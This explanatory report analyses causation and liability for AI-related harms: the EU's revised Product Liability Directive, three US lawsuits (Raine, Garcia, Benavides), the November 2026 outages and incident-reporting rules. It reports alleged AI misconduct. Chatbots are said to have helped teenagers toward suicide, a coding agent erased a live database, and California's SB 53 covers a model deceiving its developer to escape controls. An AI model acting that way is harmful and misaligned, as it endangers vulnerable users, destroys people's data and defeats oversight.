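The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes it easier for injured people to prove their case. It expressly covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products.

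A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive contains several presumptions in her favour:

- A court must presume the *defect* if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
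- It must presume the *causal link* if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- It must presume either or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties, for example because the technology is complex, and shows that what she cannot fully prove is at least likely.

The defendant can rebut all of these.

Suppose the customer shows that the prescription agent was defective because it had no limit on doses, and that her symptoms are typical of an overdose. The court then presumes that the defect caused her illness. The developer can rebut this by showing that she had an infection with the same symptoms and never took the pills. If nobody kept a blood sample and neither side can prove anything further, she wins, although she would have lost on the same evidence without the presumption.

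The presumption leaves open what a sound agent would have done. Such an agent might have refused the doubled dose, and she would not have received it, or it might only have flagged the dose to a pharmacist, who might have approved it anyway. The parties can still argue about which of these agents a customer is entitled to expect and how the pharmacist would have reacted. The presumption determines who loses if these questions remain unanswered. It therefore matters most where the default world is hard to reconstruct, as it often is with AI agents.

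Carelessness at the pharmacy would not reduce the developer's liability to the customer. Under the directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person when a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage. This rule assumes that the defect was one of the causes, so the developer could still argue that the pharmacy's actions were the only cause. The customer's own fault, such as ignoring a warning on the packet, can reduce the developer's liability.

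Earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice had prepared the way for some of these rules. According to an article on Mondaq, the court held in 2015 that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators could count as defective if their product group had a much higher failure rate than normal, even without proof that the particular device was faulty. The default in that ruling is statistical, because it uses the failure rate of a group to judge a single patient's device. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, a claimant might show that an agent makes far more dosage errors than comparable agents, without having to explain the error in her own case.

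The directive has large gaps. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and it doesn't cover property or data used for professional purposes, so a company that lost money in an outage like Amazon's could not rely on it. Its rules on defects also don't apply to a pharmacy that merely used, carelessly, an agent that wasn't defective.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of those claims. In cases based on fault, courts would have presumed, under certain conditions, a link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do. Claimants may find this link the hardest step to prove, since they must show how the system would have behaved if someone had been more careful. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it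 did so later that year. National law still governs these claims.

### Three lawsuits

Three American cases show how the parties choose their default worlds in practice. They didn't use that term, but their arguments imply the following.

| Case | What the claimants treated as normal | What the defendant treated as normal |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Teenagers in distress confide in a chatbot, and it does not help them harm themselves | Users follow the terms of use, and a chatbot refers those in distress to help |
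| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | An app for conversation protects children who use it | People encounter disturbing speech without acting on it |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Drivers rely too much on automation, and the car is designed to allow for this | Drivers watch the road, whatever the car is doing |

#### Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' complaint alleges that the chatbot helped him plan his death and presented itself as the only confidant who understood him. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and says OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide from Adam.

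OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company pointed to more than 100 times when the chatbot directed him to seek help, and to his own account of having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. According to TechSpot, the company also argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part". Gizmodo lists the relevant rules, which require parental permission for minors and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

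The referrals bear mainly on whether the chatbot behaved as it should, while the earlier suicidal thoughts bear on the but-for test. Those thoughts suggest that Adam was already in danger, but they don't show that he would have died when he did without the conversations. Courts also generally hold that a defendant must take a victim as he is, including any vulnerability that made the harm worse.

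The argument about misuse depends most on the choice of default. OpenAI's terms are a prescriptive norm that the company wrote itself. Product liability law usually compares a product with what it should do in foreseeable use, which can include use that breaks the instructions. If teenagers often use chatbots without permission, and people in crisis often talk to them about it, then Adam's use was not abnormal by this standard, even though it broke the rules.

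American courts have also tended to treat a suicide as an intervening act. Knobe and Shapiro report that a suicide usually relieves a negligent defendant of liability, unless the person who died was not in control of his actions, but does not relieve an intentional wrongdoer such as a blackmailer. They say this is because people still regard suicide as a departure from moral norms, worse than negligence but not as bad as blackmail. That seems a poor reason to deny a family compensation. They add that suicide is statistically rare, at about 0.014 percent of Americans a year, but the relevant figure is surely the much higher risk among people who have repeatedly told a chatbot that they are thinking about it.

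By 1 December 2026, families had brought 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* calls it an open question whether the law can hold the company responsible.

OpenAI faces a related claim in Florida, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what he planned. The case resembles that of Anne and the malicious Bob, and under Knobe and Shapiro's rule the gunman's crime would release the company from liability. The claimant's best reply may be to compare her case to the hotel safe example, if she can show that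 OpenAI had a duty to prevent such use.

#### Garcia

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the Character.AI chatbots, and Google over the 2024 death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The defects she alleged included the app's failure to verify users' ages. Character Technologies relied mainly on the right to free speech. It compared its chatbots to songs and games that other families had blamed for suicides in unsuccessful lawsuits.

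The comparison makes the listener's reaction the abnormal event, since millions of people hear sad songs and come to no harm. But a chatbot, unlike a song, responds to what a particular person says and could have answered differently, so there are many more points at which a different design might have changed what happened.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death. Carro and Lagnado cite his case and Adam Raine's to show how many contributions a court has to choose from, including those that parents and public authorities might have made.

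#### Benavides

In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the parked vehicle.

Tesla said that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. It also said that no car then or since would have prevented the crash. The claimants said that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let people use it elsewhere, and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

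Tesla and the claimants could both be right about the facts. Perhaps no car could have stopped in time with McGee's foot on the accelerator, and perhaps he would have kept his eyes on the road in a car without Autopilot. Tesla's comparison changes the car's ability to stop but keeps McGee's behavior the same, while the claimants' comparison changes the design earlier, so that his behavior changes too.

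In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The percentages divide fault rather than causation, since the crash may have depended entirely on both McGee and the car. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

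### If AI performance becomes the norm

The standard of reasonable care can change as technology improves, and common practice doesn't settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

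Suppose that doctors find 80 of every 100 tumours on a certain kind of scan and an AI system finds 95. If reasonable care comes to include using the system, the lawful alternative to a doctor working alone becomes a doctor working with the system. Missing a tumour that many competent doctors would have missed could then be evidence of negligence, even if the doctor's own skill has not changed. The patient's death could then depend on that negligence.

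The standard for AI systems could rise in the same way. A system that misses 10 tumours in 100 looks safe beside a doctor who misses 20, but may look defective once its competitors miss only 5. The EU directive limits this effect, because a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. Courts assess a product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control, so the default for a toaster is fixed at sale. But a manufacturer that can still update its software retains control, so the default for an AI agent may keep moving for as long as its developer supplies updates. A developer can also be liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety.

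Comparing AI systems only with one another can hide flaws they share. Systems trained on similar data might all miss the same unusual tumour, and none would look defective, even though almost any doctor would have found it. A patient could reasonably argue that she was entitled to expect a system to catch what a doctor would catch, as well as what other systems do. The phrase "entitled to expect" allows that argument because it doesn't limit the standard to how AI systems usually perform.

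An AI standard would make it easier for a court to estimate whether a tumour would have been found on a scan. If someone has kept the scan and the version of the system available at the time, the court could run the system on the scan several times and see how often it finds the tumour. Showing the scan now to the doctor who would have read it can't reproduce the answer she would have given that day.

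## How do incident reports and investigations decide that AI was the cause?

An incident report usually comes out much sooner than a court ruling, which follows a hearing of both sides. The organisation whose own system failed often writes the report, and journalists and databases then repeat its explanation. After a series of outages in the United States in November 2026, news outlets working from the same report disagreed about whether AI was the cause.

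### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email and other office services began to fail worldwide on Thursday 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. On Monday 16 November a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions there and at other large banks. By Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, had temporarily lost a classified network, and Apple had lost services including Apple Pay.

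Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the recent US tech disruptions were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" and not a coordinated attack, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with private talks, reported that bank executives and the NSA said their systems had been overwhelmed by hurried patches for software flaws that AI models had found. Two articles covering that report emphasized different causes in their headlines. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the patches, while *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) names AI.

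The explanations for the separate outages differ.

| Outage | Public explanation | Specific role reported for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A bug from July, a surge in traffic and reduced capacity | None, and an executive ruled out AI tools |
| FAA ground stop | A flood of data during work on network equipment | None in the findings so far |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Bank executives reportedly blamed patches for AI-found flaws |
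| NSA | Scheduled maintenance | The agency reportedly blamed patches for AI-found flaws |
| Apple | An internal update | Apple named none |

So botched patches could explain the outages at the banks and the NSA at most. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked those outages to botched patches. The public statements are vaguer but consistent with this. The NSA described "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", which includes installing patches. An FBI official traced the Chase bug to software that the bank had released that day, which may or may not have been a patch for a flaw found by AI.

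Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested instead that programs that write code and repair themselves had overwhelmed older systems. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, traces this theory to an unnamed contact in the technology industry. The theory is a claim about what happened, so investigators could use logs to confirm or refute it. The dispute over the two headlines is different, because both outlets could accept every fact in The Washington Sun's report.

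It isn't clear that the week needs a common explanation. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about outages, received nearly 6 million from the US in seven days, the most in a year. But there had been only three major outages in the past 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

### From discovery to patch to outage

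Suppose the reported explanation is right for one bank. The chain would run roughly as follows:

1. An AI model finds a large number of flaws in the bank's software.
2. The bank knows that attackers have similar models, so it hurries to fix the flaws before anyone exploits them.
3. It installs the patches before it has fully tested them.
4. One patch disrupts a system that others rely on.

Let D be 1 if AI finds the flaws quickly, T be 1 if there is a threat of attack, and U be 1 if the bank is willing to install urgent patches before testing them fully. Then

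O = min(D, T, U),

and changing any of the three to 0 prevents the outage. The table shows which factor Halpern and Hitchcock's witness rule selects for someone who regards only that factor as abnormal and accepts the other two as facts of life.

| Normal course of events | Selected cause | What the person would probably want changed |
|---|---|---|
| People find flaws slowly | AI's speed in finding flaws | How AI companies release models that can find flaws |
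| Banks test every patch | The bank's willingness to skip tests | How the bank installs patches |
| Nobody is likely to attack | The threat from attackers | Access to AI for attackers, or policing |

Warner's complaint that AI is moving faster than people can manage its consequences fits the first row. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, called the outages "a failure of implementation", which fits the second. The third view appears less often in the coverage, perhaps because nobody had attacked. Someone who regards all three factors as abnormal will count them all as causes.

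Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance comes close to accepting all three as normal. He told Forlini that the outages were part of a necessary phase, and likened them to closing a bridge to repair a crack. He also compared them with a breach that the patches might have prevented, whereas most people compared them with uninterrupted service.

There is some evidence about which defaults are reasonable. According to Stanciuc, Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. By the standard of 2025, the number of discoveries was about eight times normal. But Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. A bank that had planned on that scale could hardly treat fast discovery as a surprise, so an investigation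 there would more naturally examine how the bank tested patches.

"It wouldn't have happened without AI" is also ambiguous here, because AI is in the causal chain twice. If nobody had such models, there would have been fewer discoveries and less urgency. If only the bank had lacked them, attackers might have found the flaws first. A critic of AI may have the first world in mind and the bank's security team the second. They would then disagree about what AI did even if they agreed about what would have happened in each world.

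Forlini raises a question that hasn't been answered, which is whether AI tools overstated the danger of the flaws or recommended too many changes at once. If they did, they malfunctioned, which would count against them under a functional norm. If they described each flaw correctly, they worked as designed, and speed is the only reason to name AI as the cause.

### Later findings on the ground stop

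The ground stop has produced the most evidence since, and none of it concerns AI. The FAA's early findings pointed to two sites that had flooded its network with data. At one of them, in El Dorado, Arkansas, a contractor called L3Harris had been installing a new router, a device that directs traffic between networks. By early December there were four accounts of what went wrong:

- The router's maker said the device had worked as the installer configured it, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*.
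- L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper wire to fibre had made worse.
- Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress that the trouble came from installing a new router on a flawed fibre line, as reported in Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026).
- Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly and monitored the network inadequately, and that the FAA should have supervised it better. His testimony is in ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

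Part of this dispute is factual. A router can fail because someone configured it wrongly or because it can't work with a neighbouring device under any configuration, and test records should help show which happened. L3Harris disputes Duffy's claim that it didn't provide its network test logs. Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate the company, which may clarify the facts.

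But the line, the configuration and the supervision could each turn out to be a factor without which the ground stop would not have happened. Duffy had earlier faulted L3Harris for being slow to find and contain the problem, but a faster response might have shortened the ground stop without preventing it. Whether poor monitoring was a cause therefore depends on whether the outcome is defined as "a ground stop" or "a ground stop of more than four hours".

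Bedford also said he took full responsibility. That statement was about who should answer for the failure and did not identify its cause.

### One root cause or several contributing factors

According to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), Microsoft's preliminary report described a combination of a defect from a fix rolled out in July, a surge in traffic, and nearly 14 percent of capacity already offline for an unrelated reason. Load tests had missed the defect, partly because they focused on weaker hardware. Yet the headlines *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) and *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (Information Age, 2026) mentioned only the bug.

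That choice is understandable, because traffic rises and servers go offline all the time, whereas a bug departs from how software is meant to work. But the bug had been there since July, so it can't by itself explain why the service failed on 12 November and not in September. The traffic and the missing servers explain the timing better.

Companies often look for a root cause by asking "why?" repeatedly. For the imaginary bank, the answers might go like this. Payments failed because a patch was faulty. The bank installed the faulty patch because it had no time to test it. It had no time because AI had found hundreds of flaws at once. There were hundreds of flaws because programmers had been writing insecure code for decades. An analyst who stops at the third answer will name AI as the root cause, but one who asks "why?" again will blame the programmers. Engineers who look for the earliest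 decisive error in an agent's log face a similar problem, although they can't go back past the log's first step.

Even a small incident can have several possible root causes. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the coding agent Claude Code erased the live version of Alexey Grigorev's website, including years of course data, which he later recovered. According to Nolan, the root cause was a setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and removed safety checks. Neither account treats the agent's decision as the root cause, though the agent carried out the deletion.

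Accident investigators seldom name only one cause. Lauren Zabierek, who used to work at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Hanson that software needs what aviation has, where investigators "identify the root cause" of a crash and share it. But the NTSB, which is still investigating the Santa Monica collision, normally states a probable cause and the factors that contributed to it. Australia's transport investigators count something as a contributing factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious. They also include anything that probably led to another contributing factor. This is close to a but-for test with "probably" added, and investigators don't have to rank the factors. The bank's testing, AI's discoveries and the threat of attack could all count as contributing factors.

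Investigators still have to judge where a list of factors should end, and a long list can obscure the factor that would be easiest to fix. But a list lets readers see what the investigators considered. Accident investigators can also compile one more easily because international aviation rules make prevention the only purpose of an investigation, and US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. A company that writes its own account of an outage lacks this protection, and may reasonably worry that each factor it lists will be used in a claim against it.

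Software has no standing equivalent of the NTSB. The closest American body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, has had no members since January 2025. Even when it had members, it could not compel evidence, and none of its three completed reviews examined an accidental outage. On 17 November two members of Congress introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a national board to investigate cyber and AI incidents. The bill's official title refers to "root causes" in the plural, which leaves room for the board to name several causes for one incident. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass by 3 January.

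### What counts as an AI incident

Measuring how often AI causes harm means counting incidents, but the main reporting rules require different links between the AI system and the harm.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to property. Applying this definition requires a causal judgment, but the word "indirectly" sets a low bar, and the system need not have done anything wrong.

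The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase for a "serious incident" but starts from an incident or malfunction of the AI system itself. The harm must also be more severe. For example, a disruption of critical infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. The developer of a high-risk system must report an incident once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in most cases no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 counts harm as indirect if, for example, an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, so a human decision in between doesn't break the causal link. Until the developer has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

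California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" of four kinds. Three of them involve a causal judgment:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means, roughly, that a model materially contributes in specified ways to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage

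The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from another source. The law's definition of what needs reporting therefore includes the argument from substitutes, illustrated earlier by the example of the burglar and the lock.

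Two other schemes require much less. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit group, accepts alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system is "implicated". A 2021 order from the road safety regulator NHTSA requires companies to report a sufficiently serious crash if an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, and nobody has to decide whether the system contributed.

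The table applies each rule to a bank outage caused by a hurried patch for a flaw that an AI found, and to a crash in which another car hits a driverless taxi from behind at a red light.

| Rule | Is a causal judgment needed? | Bank outage | Taxi hit from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Yes, but an indirect link is enough | Probably counts | Arguable |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
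| SB 53 | For three of the four kinds | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | No, an allegation is enough | Could count | Could count |
| NHTSA order | No, only that the system was on | Not covered | Counts if serious enough |

Totals from these schemes can't be compared with each other. The crash order will include many collisions that the automated car did nothing to bring about, so its total isn't the number of crashes that AI caused. The order does stop companies from leaving out crashes because they think their cars were blameless. The EU rule should collect fewer irrelevant cases, but the developer makes the first judgment about whether its own product was a cause.

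Counting incidents by involvement works for cars because a driving system is either on or off. It would work less well for office software. If most engineers at a company use an AI tool every week, almost every change that precedes an outage will have involved one, and the count will mainly measure how widely the tools are used.

The OECD also runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning news reports. Headlines therefore have some influence on the statistics, since a story attributing an incident to AI is presumably easier to identify as an AI incident than one attributing it to patches.

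It might be better to collect incidents by their harm and record the role of AI afterwards. Hanson describes a precedent, a 2016 US presidential directive that defines a significant cyber incident by the damage it is likely to do, whether or not a hacker is involved. Under a similar rule for outages, all five of the November failures could go into the same database if they were serious enough, with "AI found the flaw", "AI wrote the code" and "AI gave the advice" as separate entries that investigators could correct later.

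### When the reporter has an interest in the answer

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app had several outages in about a week. Amazon said in a public statement that only one of them had involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". It said an engineering team's error had spread further than the company's systems should have allowed. According to the same statement, the error involved an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

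That detail is hard to reconcile with "unrelated". If the tool had given accurate advice, the engineer would presumably not have made the mistake, so the advice passes the but-for test. Amazon might answer that the engineer would otherwise have read the outdated wiki and made the same mistake unaided. Even then, the advice would correspond to the first assassin and the wiki page to the backup. Amazon could defensibly have said that AI was not the main cause, which is a claim about causal selection, but "unrelated" means that the outcome did not depend on AI at all.

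Amazon had a stronger argument when it said that none of the outages involved AI-written code, because that is a factual claim. The company also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its original reporting.

According to Nolan, CNBC and the Financial Times both saw internal Amazon documents that cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and CNBC reported that someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. The removal may have been an innocent correction, since "trend" was an exaggeration if only one outage involved AI. But Amazon also had a commercial reason to remove the reference, because it sells AI coding tools, and it had already blamed user error for the December outage involving Kiro. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. In either case, anyone who counted AI-related incidents from the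 final document alone would have missed this factor.

Others besides the companies that sell AI have an interest in how an incident is explained. The patch explanation suits the banks, because a bank that broke something while defending its customers looks more diligent than one that released a bad update. The contractor in the ground stop would rather discuss incompatible routers than its own installation. Duffy has asked for $50 billion for air traffic control, which gives him a reason to stress how old the system is. News outlets gain readers from stories about AI. None of this shows that any of these explanations is false. But an interested party can mislead without saying anything false if it chooses a default that makes its own part look normal.

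### A report that states its default

An open report would first describe the outcome precisely, including how long it lasted and how many people it affected. For each factor, it would then give the normal course of events the writer has in mind, where that standard comes from, and whether following it would have prevented the outcome. The table does this for Amazon's March incident. The first column comes from the company's statement, and the rest is invented to show the format.

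| What happened | What should have happened, and the source of that standard | Effect on the outage |
|---|---|---|
| An internal wiki was out of date | The team that changed the system updates the page (company policy) | Probably prevents it, since the tool would have had correct information |
| An AI tool gave inaccurate advice | The tool warns that its source is old (design document) | May prevent it, if the engineer heeds the warning |
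| An engineer followed the advice | The engineer checks it against the live system (training manual) | Prevents it, if the check reveals the mistake |
| The error spread widely | New changes reach a few customers first (engineering standard) | Does not prevent it, but makes it smaller |

Like any proposed default, the standards should date from before the incident. If no standard existed for the AI tool, that is worth recording, because otherwise the tool's conduct will look normal by default.

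The report would also name its author, state the author's stake in the result, keep earlier drafts, and mark which answers in the last column come from tests and which are guesses. A reader who thinks the engineer would have ignored a warning could then challenge the second row with evidence about how engineers respond to warnings. A reader who thinks a tool should refuse to give advice based on an old page would instead have to argue for a stricter standard.
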